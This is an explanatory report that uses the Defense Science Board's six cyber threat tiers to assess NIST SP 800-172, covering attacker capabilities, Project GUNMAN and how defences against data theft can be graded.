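# The Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers as a test of NIST SP 800-172

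## What are the six tiers and SP 800-172, and why compare them?

The six cyber threat tiers rank attackers on computer systems by skill and resources. They run from Tier I, the lowest, for people who use attack tools that others wrote, to Tier VI, the highest, for states that combine hacking with spies and physical access. The scale comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report on how well American military systems would withstand cyber attack.

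NIST SP 800-172 is a catalogue of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. "SP" stands for "special publication". US government agencies can impose the requirements on contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified information likely to attract capable attackers.

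The Board ranked attackers and NIST listed defences, so comparing the two lets us ask how strong an attacker NIST's requirements could hold off. The answer matters to defence contractors. It also matters to companies that train advanced AI models, because a thief who copies a model can run it.

### The Board and its report

The Defense Science Board is a federal advisory committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its reports do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position, so the tiers are expert opinion and have no legal force.

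William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, commissioned the study on 19 May 2011 because he was concerned about the military's dependence on its networks. Over three decades the United States had gained a large advantage by networking almost every component of its forces, so an enemy who got into the networks could take much of that advantage away. In 2010 Lynn had described in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* how an infected flash drive led to a significant compromise of classified military networks in 2008. He asked the Board for strategies to make military systems more resilient to cyber attack and, if possible, for ways to measure that resilience.

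The 24-member task force worked for 18 months, heard more than 50 briefings from officials, companies, universities and national laboratories, and finished gathering information in August 2012. The report came out in January 2013, but it describes attackers' capabilities as they were in 2012. The Board also prepared versions at higher classification levels, so the public text may leave out some of the evidence behind its judgements.

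According to public evidence, the Pentagon's own red teams (staff who play the attacker in tests and exercises) invariably got into its networks using methods from the bottom two tiers. They worked in small groups, had little time and used tools that anyone could download. The disruption was typically so great that the organisers had to reset the exercise and carry on without the intrusion. The Defense Science Board reasoned that if a few smart people could do that in a few days, an adversary with large amounts of people, time and money could do far more. It used a scale of attackers to discuss that difference.

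For the measurement half of its assignment, the task force searched business, academia and government for a metric that could determine or predict how secure a given system is, and found none. The tiers rank attackers, so they do not measure whether a particular network would survive a Tier III attack.

The six tiers fall into three pairs:

- Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known vulnerabilities.
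- Attackers in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new vulnerabilities and exploit them.
- Attackers in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and years of work to create vulnerabilities, even in systems with strong protection.

The Board judged that only a few countries had reached the top two tiers by 2012, and gave the United States, China and Russia as examples.

### The security terms

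A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do things its owner does not want. It becomes a known vulnerability once somebody discloses it publicly, whether or not a user has installed the fix. A phone that is three weeks behind on updates probably has a few. Disclosure helps attackers as well as defenders, because both read the notices. The Board cited a count by the security company Symantec of nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities in 2011, and noted that ready-made attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000. With such a toolkit, almost anyone could attack a machine that still lacked the fix.

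An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Suppose someone opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice, and hidden code in it uses a flaw in the document viewer to install a program that records passwords. The flaw is the vulnerability, and the hidden code is the exploit.

A zero-day is a flaw that a product's maker does not know about when an attacker first uses it. The name comes from the zero days the maker has had to fix it. A zero-day is like a burglar's discovery, kept secret, that a popular lock springs open when struck in one spot. He can enter any house with that lock, and even careful owners cannot buy a corrected lock because the manufacturer does not know it needs to make one.

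In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches the victim through something the victim buys or receives from someone else. For example, a criminal might alter a card terminal on its way to a shop so that it copies the details of every card customers use. The Board observed that criminals routinely put altered card readers into cash machines, which is a similar but cruder attack because the machine is usually already in place.

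In the Defense Science Board's main historical case, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters containing Soviet bugs reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The bugs transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Soviet agents had inserted them using their access at customs checkpoints. Because the agents added the weakness themselves rather than exploiting a mistake by IBM, it was a created vulnerability, or in the Board's phrase an "operationally introduced" one.

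### What the two NIST publications require, and of whom

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect even though it is not classified. It ranges from names and Social Security numbers to critical defence information, according to the technology outlet TFiR. If a small machine shop makes a bracket for a military aircraft, for example, the technical drawings it keeps on its own office server may well be CUI.

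That arrangement is common, and it worries both the Board and NIST. The Board wrote that the Pentagon and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses" of system design information, including decades of combat knowledge that an adversary could not recreate in a laboratory. An attacker can steal such material from a supplier that holds a copy, without breaking into the Pentagon.

SP 800-171 is NIST's baseline for protecting CUI on the systems of contractors and other nonfederal organisations. It focuses mainly on confidentiality, which means keeping outsiders from reading the information. NIST says the requirements are not designed to fully address high-end threats.

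SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), adds enhanced requirements to the baseline for that purpose, and these also aim to keep CUI accurate and available. They apply only where the CUI is connected to a critical program or a high value asset. The Pentagon, for instance, counts a program as critical if it significantly increases military capability or extends the life of an essential system. Even then, the requirements cover only the parts of the organisation's system that handle this CUI or protect the parts that do, and a company can limit the work by isolating those parts from the rest of its network.

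Neither publication binds a company unless an agency writes the requirements into a contract, grant or other agreement. For SP 800-172, the agency generally decides first that a program is critical, then selects the enhanced requirements it considers necessary for the mission and the risk. It isn't expected to select all of them. Many requirements also contain blanks that someone has to fill in, such as how often a company must restore its systems to a trusted state. The contractor has an obligation only after these steps. Two contractors can therefore both be "under SP 800-172" and have quite different defences, so the number alone doesn't prove that either is secure.

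Outside these agreements, any organisation may adopt the requirements voluntarily. For example, an AI developer with no CUI on its systems has no duty to follow SP 800-172 but can use it to protect its own secrets.

### Two editions

SP 800-172 has had two final editions. NIST published the first in February 2021, after drafts numbered SP 800-171B. It released Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) under the same title on 13 May 2026, with expanded requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the new edition's number would match Revision 3 of SP 800-171. According to NIST's publication page, the new edition supersedes the 2021 one.

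The 2021 edition still matters because the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), uses 24 of its requirements for Level 3, the highest level. According to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), the Pentagon will need further rulemaking before it adds Revision 3 to the scheme. Other agencies may start writing the new requirements into selected contracts sooner. One contractor may therefore have to meet the 2021 edition while another has to meet the 2026 one, so a claim about SP 800-172 is unclear unless it names the edition.

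### Why a comparison is needed

Both editions address the same opponent, the advanced persistent threat (APT). NIST defines an APT as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several routes, including computers, physical access and deception. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it.

Much of that definition describes dangerous behaviour, such as persistence and adaptability, but it is a very loose measure of an attacker's strength. On a plain reading, it fits a well-funded Tier IV criminal team that finds zero-days and sends convincing fake emails. It also fits a Tier VI intelligence service, which can do those things and also bribe an employee or tamper with a chip before delivery. A company might catch the criminal team by watching its network for odd behaviour. But if the weakness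 is inside a processor the company bought, and stays dormant until triggered, there may be no odd behaviour to see. The label APT covers both attackers, so a buyer who is promised protection against "the APT" can't tell which one the promise includes.

In SP 800-172, Ross and colleagues decline to say which kinds of threat or attack would warrant the enhanced requirements. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) kept the sentence stating this in the final public draft of Revision 3.

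The sentence concerns when an agency should impose the requirements, a decision NIST leaves to the agency, which knows its own programs and the risks to them. Ross and colleagues do consider attackers, listing each requirement's intended effects on an adversary, such as delaying the attack or exposing it. But the lists don't include how capable an adversary can be before a measure stops having the intended effect. A measure might delay a Tier II attacker for a year and a Tier VI attacker for an afternoon, but both effects would be listed as a delay.

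The Board's tiers could supply the missing scale, but there is no sign that NIST used them. The reference list of the 2021 edition includes a government audit of weapon system cybersecurity and a National Security Agency threat framework, but not the Board's report, which was eight years old by then. The report is also absent from the 26 references in the 2025 draft of Revision 3, though NIST could have changed that list before publishing the final version in May 2026.

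The two documents are also an imperfect match. The Board was concerned with whether the Pentagon's own systems, including weapons, would still work in a war, while NIST was writing for outside organisations that hold sensitive files. A requirement can keep drawings secret and still not help an aircraft whose electronics an enemy has sabotaged. The tiers still apply because they describe the attacker, and the foreign intelligence service that might sabotage the aircraft may also want the drawings.

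No official body is known to have graded SP 800-172 by tier, so any such grade is an inference. Readers can check it by comparing the text of the requirements with what an attacker at each tier can do.

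## What separates each tier from the one below it?

The Defense Science Board defined the six tiers in a table of short descriptions, then explained them in a few paragraphs with examples. The third column below shows the main change at each step up the scale.

| Tier | Who belongs in it | What is new | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who run attacks that others designed | Nothing: this is the lowest tier | Phishing: an email from an unknown sender that carries malicious code |
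| II | More experienced attackers who exploit publicly known flaws | They write their own tools | Spear-phishing: a malicious attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Attackers who break in by new means, often to steal data and sell it | They find unknown flaws | None |
| IV | Criminal or state professionals | They work in organised, well-funded teams | Flame, a complex virus that came to light in 2012, and the attack that led to Operation Buckshot Yankee |
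| V | States that tamper with commercial products and services | They insert flaws during a product's life | Altered hardware placed in a target's system (Tier V or VI) |
| VI | States that use all their military and intelligence means | They combine hacking with spies and physical access, in many operations at once | Project GUNMAN, the Soviet typewriter operation |

The Board also drew the tiers as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because a vast number of people can attack at Tiers I and II, and narrow at the top because only a few states can operate there. The drawing gives each tier a nominal investment in dollars, which is roughly what an attacker must spend to operate at that level. The text gives prices only for the two ends of the scale. Judging by the definition of Tier I, an attacker there needs to buy little more than a ready-made toolkit for $40 to $4,000. Tiers V and VI take billions.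 A billion dollars is 250,000 times the price of the most expensive toolkit, and the boundaries between Tiers II and V fall somewhere in that gap.

### Tier I to Tier II: writing one's own tools

A Tier I attacker relies on others for the malicious code, the delivery method and the plan of attack. The Board noted that these attackers are known as "script kiddies" and want to brag about an attack as much as to do any particular damage. For example, a teenager might download a toolkit, enter the address of his school's website and press a button. If the toolkit fails because the school runs a slightly different version of the software, he can't change the code to make it work.

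Tier II attackers can write a program that exploits a publicly known flaw and adjust it to the victim's system. They are also more likely than Tier I attackers to have a definite aim, such as stealing a company's financial data.

The Board's two email examples don't illustrate this step well. Spear-phishing differs from phishing in that the attacker knows more about the victim. The crudest kind uses a loose connection, such as a shared social network, and the best kind impersonates a boss or a close friend. None of that requires programming. The teenager could buy a malicious attachment and send it in the head teacher's name, which would match the Board's example of a Tier II attack but still meet its definition of Tier I.

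The Board pointed out that low-tier attackers can also use very sophisticated tools once somebody else has developed and exposed them.

### Tier II to Tier III: finding unknown flaws

The step from Tier II to Tier III matters most to anyone who relies on software updates. Installing the fix stops a Tier II attacker's exploit, but a Tier III attacker can find a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, so the exploit may work even on an up-to-date computer.

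The better test for Tier III is whether an attacker can find new vulnerabilities. The Board wrote in its executive summary that attackers in Tiers III and IV have enough expertise to do this. Its table is less clear because it describes Tier III attackers as focusing on "the discovery and use of unknown malicious code", and unknown code can exploit a known flaw. For example, an attacker can disguise an old program so that a virus scanner misses it, but an exploit in that program still won't work on a computer with the fix. The Board cited Symantec's count of more than 400 million variants of malicious software that tried to exploit the nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities of 2011, or about 80,000 variants per flaw.

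The table also describes Tier III attackers as skilled at installing rootkits, which are programs that help an intruder stay hidden. When an application requests a list of the files in a folder, for example, a rootkit can intercept the request to the operating system and leave the intruder's files off the list. A "user mode" rootkit works among ordinary applications, while a "kernel mode" rootkit works in the core of the operating system, which is normally closed to users. The Board considered the core the most reliable place for a rootkit. Tier III attackers often use data-mining tools, and they target executives and other key people whose information they can sell to other criminals.

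### Tier III to Tier IV: organised and funded teams

Attackers in Tiers III and IV use software and reach their victims through the internet. The Board says a major difference is scale, because Tier IV consists of larger, well-organised teams that work for a state or a criminal group.

Tier IV attackers work in teams, which can do more than a talented individual. Someone working alone who finds a zero-day in a popular email program still has to turn it into a reliable exploit, set up servers to receive the stolen files, and read those files, perhaps in a language he doesn't know. If the maker fixes the flaw, he has to start again. A Tier IV team has specialists for each job and can look for the next flaw while it is still using the current one.

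The Board placed Flame in Tier IV because the software was so complex that a well-funded professional team had most likely written it. This inference seems reasonable, since such a large and intricate program takes many hours of skilled work.

The other Tier IV example is harder to judge. Operation Buckshot Yankee was the Pentagon's response to a 2008 intrusion that began with an infected flash drive, but the Board used the name for the attack itself. It rated the attack's complexity and sophistication as Tier IV without explaining why in the public text. *Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation*, a critical commentary on the website GlobalSecurity.org, identifies the malicious program as Agent.btz and calls the rating inflated. It argues that the program had a lasting impact because it showed that the Pentagon was no better than anyone else at keeping viruses off its networks. The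 commentary offers no technical analysis either, and it misidentifies the other Tier IV example as Stuxnet instead of Flame. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the Board's rating is right, but it does show that an attack can succeed against an important target without being sophisticated.

### Tier IV to Tier V: inserting flaws

A Tier IV team, however large, can develop a zero-day exploit only if the product's maker has made a mistake that the team can find. A Tier V attacker can add a weakness to the product himself, for example by getting a job with the maker.

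The Board described Tier V attackers as states that have an active programme to influence commercial products during design, development or manufacture, or that can alter products in the supply chain. These attackers can plant malicious software or modified hardware for later use, like the Board's "cyber time bomb". The weakness remains even if the victim configures the product perfectly and installs every update.

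### Tier V to Tier VI: spies, physical access and scale

At Tier VI, a state uses the rest of its military and intelligence services alongside its hackers. The Board mentioned bribery and blackmail by spies, as well as physical or electronic means of getting close to a target. For example, a service that can't reach a laboratory's computers through the internet might blackmail a technician into plugging in a device, or place a receiver in the flat next door.

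The definition of Tier VI also includes scale. The Board accepted that an attacker with Tier VI methods and enough time could arguably penetrate almost any target. But such operations are slow, complicated and expensive, so it reserved Tier VI for states with the money, people and equipment to conduct many at once.

Both method and scale therefore change at Tier VI, and an attacker could meet one requirement without the other. A small state might carry out one excellent operation every few years, using a bribed insider and a specially altered device. Its method would be Tier VI, but it couldn't meet the scale requirement, so by the Board's reasoning the state would rank lower.

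### Project GUNMAN

Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviets bugged sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters at US diplomatic missions in Moscow and Leningrad, an operation the Americans called Project GUNMAN. The Selectric was advanced office equipment, and the Board compared it to a computer. Soviet technicians replaced one internal part, the comb support bar, with a device that looked the same from the outside and transmitted the keystrokes unencrypted.

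The device was hard to detect. It transmitted in bursts to defeat the equipment Americans used to search for bugs. Parts of the typewriter served as its antenna and supplied its power, and its integrated circuits used a design technology that National Security Agency (NSA) engineers had never seen. The Soviets had also made it easy to install and maintain.

Soviet agents had planted microphones in US diplomatic buildings for so long that the Americans assumed they used only audio devices, which made a bug that recorded typing easy to miss. A new embassy building in Moscow, begun in 1979, contained so many microphones that the United States eventually rejected it. The Soviets also had access to goods at customs, so they did not have to break into the embassy.

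The United States learned of the operation only because a friendly foreign intelligence service had suffered a similar attack and passed on a warning. Even with the warning, recovering the equipment and finding the device took several months. About 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week and X-rayed the machines. When they saw something odd in a typewriter, they first debated whether the Soviets had put it there or IBM had added memory circuits. They then needed more time to work out what the device did.

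The Board argued that a modern version was very feasible. In its hypothetical example, an attacker opens a computer chip's package and replaces the silicon with a modified piece. The chip passes every test and works normally until something triggers it, such as a particular input, a set of geographic coordinates or a certain aircraft speed. It might then destroy itself, give wrong answers or leak information. Chips in 2012 could have more than two billion transistors, and the Board estimated that fully testing such a chip would take years. The engineers who examined the typewriters had far simpler circuits to check and knew there was something to find.

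The Board introduced GUNMAN as an example of a "Tier V-VI threat" but labelled its picture of the device Tier VI. Tier VI fits the definitions better. Replacing a part before delivery would be enough for Tier V, but the Soviets also used their control of customs and a listening post near the target, both resources of a state intelligence service. Sixteen typewriters in two buildings are weak evidence of scale by themselves. The microphones in the new embassy are better evidence, because the Soviets must have been running both operations during some of the same years.

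### The tier of the attacker and the tier of the method

The Board's definitions rank people and organisations, but most of its examples rank techniques. It called phishing a Tier I threat, for example, without meaning that everyone who sends a phishing email is a Tier I attacker. Here, the tier of the attacker means the highest level of capability an attacker has, and the tier of the method means the level of the technique used in one particular operation.

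The two often differ because powerful attackers use the lowest-level method that will achieve their objective, which is the first of the Board's three cautions about them. A zero-day loses much of its value once a victim discovers it and tells the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. A tampered chip may have taken years to prepare, and a victim who found it would inspect every other chip from the same source. A phishing email reveals none of the attacker's advanced methods, and investigators may not be able to tell it from the thousands that ordinary criminals send. If an employee at an aircraft company will give her password to a fake login page, a Tier VI intelligence service has no reason to use a more advanced method.

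The Board's second caution was that states may use other groups as proxies. An intelligence service could give a criminal gang an exploit that the gang could never have written, and the gang would then operate above its own tier. The Board thought this especially likely in countries that separate the state from business and society less strictly than the United States does. It may be hard to tell there whether a software company that helps with an attack is private or part of the state.

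Scale is the subject of the third caution, which is why it forms part of the boundary between Tiers V and VI.

An attacker's tier is difficult to work out from a single incident. If a company finds a Tier II exploit on its network, the attacker may belong to Tier II or any tier above it. If it finds a Tier IV exploit, the attacker may still belong to a lower tier, because a state could have lent the exploit to a weaker group, or a Tier I attacker could have downloaded it after somebody exposed it. An investigator needs other evidence, such as how the intruders behaved inside the network and what they chose to steal.

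Suppose a company's email filter stops a phishing message from a Tier VI intelligence service. The filter has blocked a Tier I method, but the service still has its zero-days, spies and access to suppliers. The blocked email is therefore no evidence that the company could withstand the attacker who sent it. Likewise, a fair test of security requirements such as SP 800-172 has to identify which methods they stop and what a stronger attacker could try next.

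### Two weak points in the scheme

The first weak point is an inconsistency. At the start of its chapter on the threat, the Board described three classes of attacker:

- those who rely on others to develop malicious code
- those who write their own tools for publicly known flaws and also discover new ones
- those with the resources to create vulnerabilities

Tier II attackers write their own tools to exploit known flaws, so by this description they belong in the middle class with Tiers III and IV, leaving only Tier I at the bottom. But the same chapter also divides the threat into three levels of two tiers each, which groups Tier II with Tier I.

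The classes reasonably group attackers by skill, since a person who can write an exploit has more in common with a Tier III attacker than with someone who only downloads tools. The pairs group them by whether the flaws they exploit are already public. An organisation that promptly installs published fixes can block the exploits of both Tier I and Tier II, whoever wrote them. This makes the pairs more useful for judging defences, so Tier II belongs in the bottom pair when the tiers serve as a test of SP 800-172.

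The scale's second weakness is that it combines several qualities in one ranking. Skill separates Tier II from Tier III, while organisation and money separate Tier III from Tier IV. Tier V is distinguished by access to products before the victim receives them, and Tier VI by access to spies and the ability to run many operations. An attacker can be strong in one of these qualities and weak in another. For example, a rich criminal gang may buy its zero-days because none of its members can find one, and a secret police force may be very good at blackmail but poor at programming.

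The Board's own example of criminals who put altered card readers into cash machines doesn't fit its tier definitions. Inserting modified hardware is a Tier V method according to the text, but the definitions allow only states into Tiers V and VI. The criminals are plainly not equal to a state that can tamper with a processor at the factory, because they have physical access and a simple device but not the money or skill that the rest of the definition assumes.

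Some of the definitions also include motives, such as the Tier I attacker's wish to brag and the Tier III attacker's plan to sell what he steals. Motive doesn't affect how capable an attacker is. A Tier III attacker who gave the stolen files to a newspaper would be just as hard to keep out as one who sold them. Elsewhere in its report, the Board treated intent and capability as separate parts of a threat, which is clearer.

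Other researchers have separated these qualities. Cyber Prep, a method from the MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the US government, rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, who describe the method in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, acknowledge that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a later MITRE survey for the Department of Homeland Security, divides capability itself into resources, methods and routes of attack. With separate ratings, the secret police force could score high on human access and low on software, but a buyer would no longer get a single number.

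Llansó's doctoral dissertation, *A Capability-Centric Approach to Cyber Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2018), tried to keep the Board's tiers and make them more precise. It compared BluGen, an automated cyber risk assessment program he had helped to develop, with an older method that relied on human analysts. Llansó found the Board's definitions too general for either method, so he listed specific abilities for each tier in seven categories, including discovering vulnerabilities, gaining physical access and influencing people. A Tier I attacker, for instance, can defeat weak passwords and weak commercial encryption. He also assumed that an attacker at any tier has all the abilities of the tiers below, which would not be true of the secret police force.

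The dissertation also has some evidence on whether people apply the tiers consistently. As part of the older method, two teams of three analysts rated possible attacks on the same system from 1 to 6, according to which of the Board's tiers could carry them out. Llansó reported that the teams gave the same attack different scores more than 80 per cent of the time. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from only two small teams, each with one member who had three months' experience. He also had an interest in showing that human scoring was unreliable, because his own program was the alternative. The disagreement may have come partly from the older method rather than from the tiers, but it is still a good reason to ask anyone who assigns a tier to an attack which ability decided the rating.

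## What counts as defending against a tier?

The Defense Science Board set a different goal for each pair of tiers. It wanted the Pentagon to keep out attacks from Tiers I and II, limit the damage from Tiers III and IV, and make attacks from Tiers V and VI more expensive. It also wanted the United States to deter Tier V and VI attackers, because it thought a full defence against them was impossible.

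Tiers I and II are the easiest to defend against. According to the Board, most successful attacks on Pentagon networks resulted from staff mistakes or out-of-date software in firewalls and detection systems. Defenders already understood most of these attacks and could have prevented them by installing updates. The Board therefore expected every military system to withstand both tiers.

Updates aren't enough against Tiers III and IV, whose attackers find new flaws. For these tiers, the Board called for further measures such as consequence management, which means limiting the harm from a successful attack. Suppose a virus shuts down the computers that an air base uses to order fuel. The base might keep its aircraft flying by ordering fuel by radio while technicians restore the computers from clean copies.

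Deterrence means convincing an enemy that it would lose more from an attack than it would gain. The Board wanted the United States to be able to retaliate with cyber attacks, conventional weapons and, in the most extreme case, nuclear weapons. It thought this would work against Tiers V and VI because they consist of a few states with a lot to lose. It also believed investigators could identify who was behind any attack big enough to seriously harm the country, since such an attack would take extensive planning and leave clues. Terrorists and lone attackers might not care about retaliation, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its defences to stop them.

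Ordinary defences still have some value against the top tiers. The Board wanted to make each operation require more resources so that a state could carry out fewer of them.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

This strategy came from a simple model in which risk depends on three things, each of which the Board divided in two:

- Threat is the attacker's intent and capability.
- Vulnerability covers the flaws that any complex system has and the ones an attacker puts there.
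- Consequence is the harm to the system, which may be fixable or fatal.

The Board gave no formula for combining the three. It found no credible way to reduce any of them to zero, so it recommended working on all of them together. The Pentagon was spending much of its money and effort on the flaws that any complex system has, and the task force called defence alone "a failed strategy". It cited a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showing that defensive software had kept growing more complex while the average successful attack still needed about the same amount of code. Defenders have to protect every part of a system from attackers who can concentrate on the weakest one.

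The model helps explain why the goals differ by tier. Installing updates reduces vulnerability, which is enough against an attacker who needs a known flaw. If the attacker can find or create another flaw, the defender also has to reduce the consequences. Deterrence targets the attacker's intent and is the main option left when the attacker can get into almost any system.

### Isolating a small force

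A threat to retaliate is only credible if the weapons will work after the enemy has attacked. The Board judged that protecting every military system from the most advanced attacks was neither feasible nor affordable, so it recommended protecting the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces. For example, the Air Force might choose 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds.

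Those 20 aircraft would stay off the networks the rest of the fleet used. They would never fly ordinary missions, because each mission gives more people access to an aircraft, and one of them might tamper with it. The isolated aircraft would probably be slightly less capable in peacetime because they couldn't use all the shared systems that help the others. But the Board expected them to be far more capable than the rest in a war with a strong cyber attacker.

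The task force roughly estimated that its recommended defences against low- and mid-tier attackers would cost under $50 million a year, and it thought the Pentagon could have them in place in 6 to 18 months. It estimated that protecting the nuclear forces and the selected conventional forces would cost over $500 million a year and take three to five years. By these estimates, protecting a small part of the Pentagon's forces from the top tiers would cost more than ten times as much a year as the new defences for everything else.

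The lower figure is only part of the cost of defending the Pentagon's networks. The department already spent heavily on this, and the Board expected the total to stay about the same because automation would free up staff. The higher figure covers nuclear and conventional forces together, although *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*, a summary published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes protecting the nuclear deterrent as the most expensive recommendation by far. The nuclear forces were already well isolated, and the Board warned that costs could quickly reach billions of dollars if the Pentagon completely isolated or redesigned the conventional ones.

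### Defences for Tiers I to IV

For everything outside the protected force, the Board recommended a common set of minimum standards, which it compared to a building code. Networks could differ, but each would have to meet the code. The main requirements were to:

- divide the network into segments, so that staff can disconnect an infected part before the infection spreads
- monitor the network continuously, including behind the firewall
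- install updates automatically, and isolate old systems that no longer receive them
- audit each segment every 12 to 18 months
- have another way to communicate if intruders control the main network
- be able to return systems to a state that their owners trust.

The State Department had already done some of this on a network of 100,000 desktop computers. It aimed to scan them every 36 to 72 hours and fix the worst problems daily. It also published each office's results to pressure weak performers to improve.

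Defence contractors are an example closer to the companies that SP 800-172 covers. After advanced attacks on several of them in 2005, the largest contractors appointed security chiefs, wrote network standards typically based on NIST's, and required managers who failed an audit to answer to the chief executive and the board of directors. The Defense Science Board reported that these contractors still couldn't block all mid- and high-tier attacks and weren't perfect even against low-tier ones. But attacks on them had become more expensive, and their security staff had more time to hunt for intruders.

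That extra time matters because strong attackers hide among weak ones, and stopping the crude attacks automatically makes the unusual one easier to see.

The Board also listed nine kinds of commercial product and the tiers each addressed. Tools that keep servers correctly configured and updated addressed only Tiers I and II, while tools that search huge volumes of network records for signs of an intruder addressed Tiers I to IV. This fits the definitions, since an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw may still behave oddly once inside. None of the products directly addressed Tiers V and VI.

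Returning to a trusted state is perhaps the hardest requirement. A company can keep a clean master copy of its software and reinstall it after an attack. But an attacker can hide malicious code in the system and wait for a routine update to copy it into the master. Each time the company tried to remove the code, it would then reinstall it. Tools for checking master copies existed, but they needed too much human work for wide use. Even a perfect copy wouldn't remove a flaw built into the hardware.

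### Keeping a mission going and keeping a secret

The Board defined resilience as the ability to keep operating acceptably despite disruption. That is a sensible goal for an air force, but a private organisation may mainly want to keep a secret, such as the drawings for a missile part or the weights of an advanced AI model, which are the learned numbers needed to run it.

A company can't deter a state, because it has no weapons to retaliate with and its government's deterrent offers little protection against theft. The Board wrote that adversaries who had infiltrated American systems for years were "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". Its strategy was to deter a catastrophic attack, such as one that cut off a country's electricity. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013), a commentary on the Board's report, also distinguishes the espionage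 that the Pentagon faces every day from the attacks a state might launch in a war. The recommendations it calls sensible are those for wartime. A quiet theft is also harder to trace than a large attack. The Board accepted that identifying who was behind an isolated attack could be slow and difficult.

Recovery doesn't help much either. If an attacker deletes the missile drawings, the company can restore them from a backup, but if he copies them, nothing it does to its own computers will remove his copy. In the Board's terms, the deletion is fixable and the theft may be fatal. Some thefts are less serious because the secret is easy to replace, like a password, or soon goes out of date.

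Backups can even make a secret less safe. Suppose a company keeps three copies of a file in separate places, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching each one. He has to reach all three to destroy the file, so the company has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping at least one. He has to reach only one to steal it, so the chance that the file stays secret is about 73 per cent. With a single copy, both chances would be 90 per cent.

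Some of the Board's advice also applies to preventing theft. The defences for Tiers I to IV make theft harder, especially updates, segmentation and monitoring. Isolation may transfer best, because a company can keep its most valuable files on a few separate computers, let very few people use those computers and accept slower work there, much as the Air Force might isolate 20 aircraft. But the Board relied mainly on deterrence and recovery against attackers who get past the defences. A company with a secret can't count on either, so it has to stop attackers before they copy the file.

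### Four grades

The later comparison of SP 800-172 with the tiers uses four grades, which come from neither the Board nor NIST. Each grade describes how well one defence works against one method of attack when the attacker wants to steal a secret.

In one simple Tier I method, an attacker emails a company's staff an attachment that exploits a known flaw in their document viewer. If someone opens the attachment, a program installs itself and searches for technical drawings to copy.

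| Grade | What happens to the attack | A defence with this grade against the email |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | It fails before the attacker can reach the secret | Installing the fix for the document viewer |
| Detects and contains it | The attacker gets in, but defenders stop him before he copies the secret | Monitoring that cuts off the infected computer before the drawings leave |
| Only raises its cost | It can still succeed, but needs more time, money or risk | Training staff to recognise suspicious emails |
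| Has no answer | The defence makes no real difference | Encrypting the drawings on the computer's disk |

Training gets a low grade because the attacker needs only one person to make a mistake. The Board described an April 2011 test in which a technology organisation sent about 2,000 employees a fake email about their taxes that appeared to come from its chief financial officer. Almost half clicked on the link. Even if training had reduced that to one in a hundred, about 20 people would still have clicked.

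Encryption is a good defence against someone who steals a switched-off laptop. But a computer has to decrypt a drawing before an employee can work on it, and a malicious program running on that computer can copy the drawing then.

Monitoring counts as defending against a tier only if it's fast enough to contain the attack. If the alarm sounds an hour after attackers have taken the drawings, the company has detected the attack but hasn't contained it. An air force might still call that a success if its aircraft could fly the next morning.

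Grades also change with the attack method. Installing the fix blocks this email but not one that exploits a zero-day in the same viewer.

All four grades assume that the organisation uses the defence properly, and many don't. The Board heard about one person who let a red team in through the same known vulnerability two years in a row, and who complained to the testers in the second year about the first year's lapse.

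### What a grade can tell a reader without a metric

The Board's findings are a serious objection to grading defences at all. It found no metric for a system's security, and it concluded that many tests can reveal a weakness but none can prove that a system is secure. Security is hard to predict partly because small changes can have large effects. Altering a few critical bits in the software that aims a weapon can make the weapon useless, while altering millions of bits elsewhere may hardly matter.

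Measurement was still a problem more than a decade later. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) warns that easily measured qualities, such as a system's availability, can distract people from security, which is hard to measure. This is especially a problem for anyone protecting secrets, because a thief can copy a file without affecting availability. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) finds a similar gap at the national level, where policymakers lack the evidence to say how secure the digital world is or which policies improve its security most.

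The Board advised the Pentagon not to require that a system be "protected against a Tier III-IV threat", because testers would then have to certify it against flaws that nobody had discovered. It preferred requirements that testers could check, such as a working backup communications link.

Likewise, a claim that SP 800-172 makes a company "secure against Tier III" would be untestable. A claim about one defence and one method is narrower, and testers can check it by installing the fix for the document viewer, sending the malicious attachment and seeing whether the attack works.

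Some defences can be graded even against unknown flaws. A computer with no connection to any network blocks every exploit that has to arrive over the internet, whether or not anyone has discovered the flaw. It doesn't block an infected flash drive like the one in the 2008 intrusion. So a reader can also learn from the grade what the attacker would have to try next, and whether that needs a programmer, a bribed employee or access to a factory.

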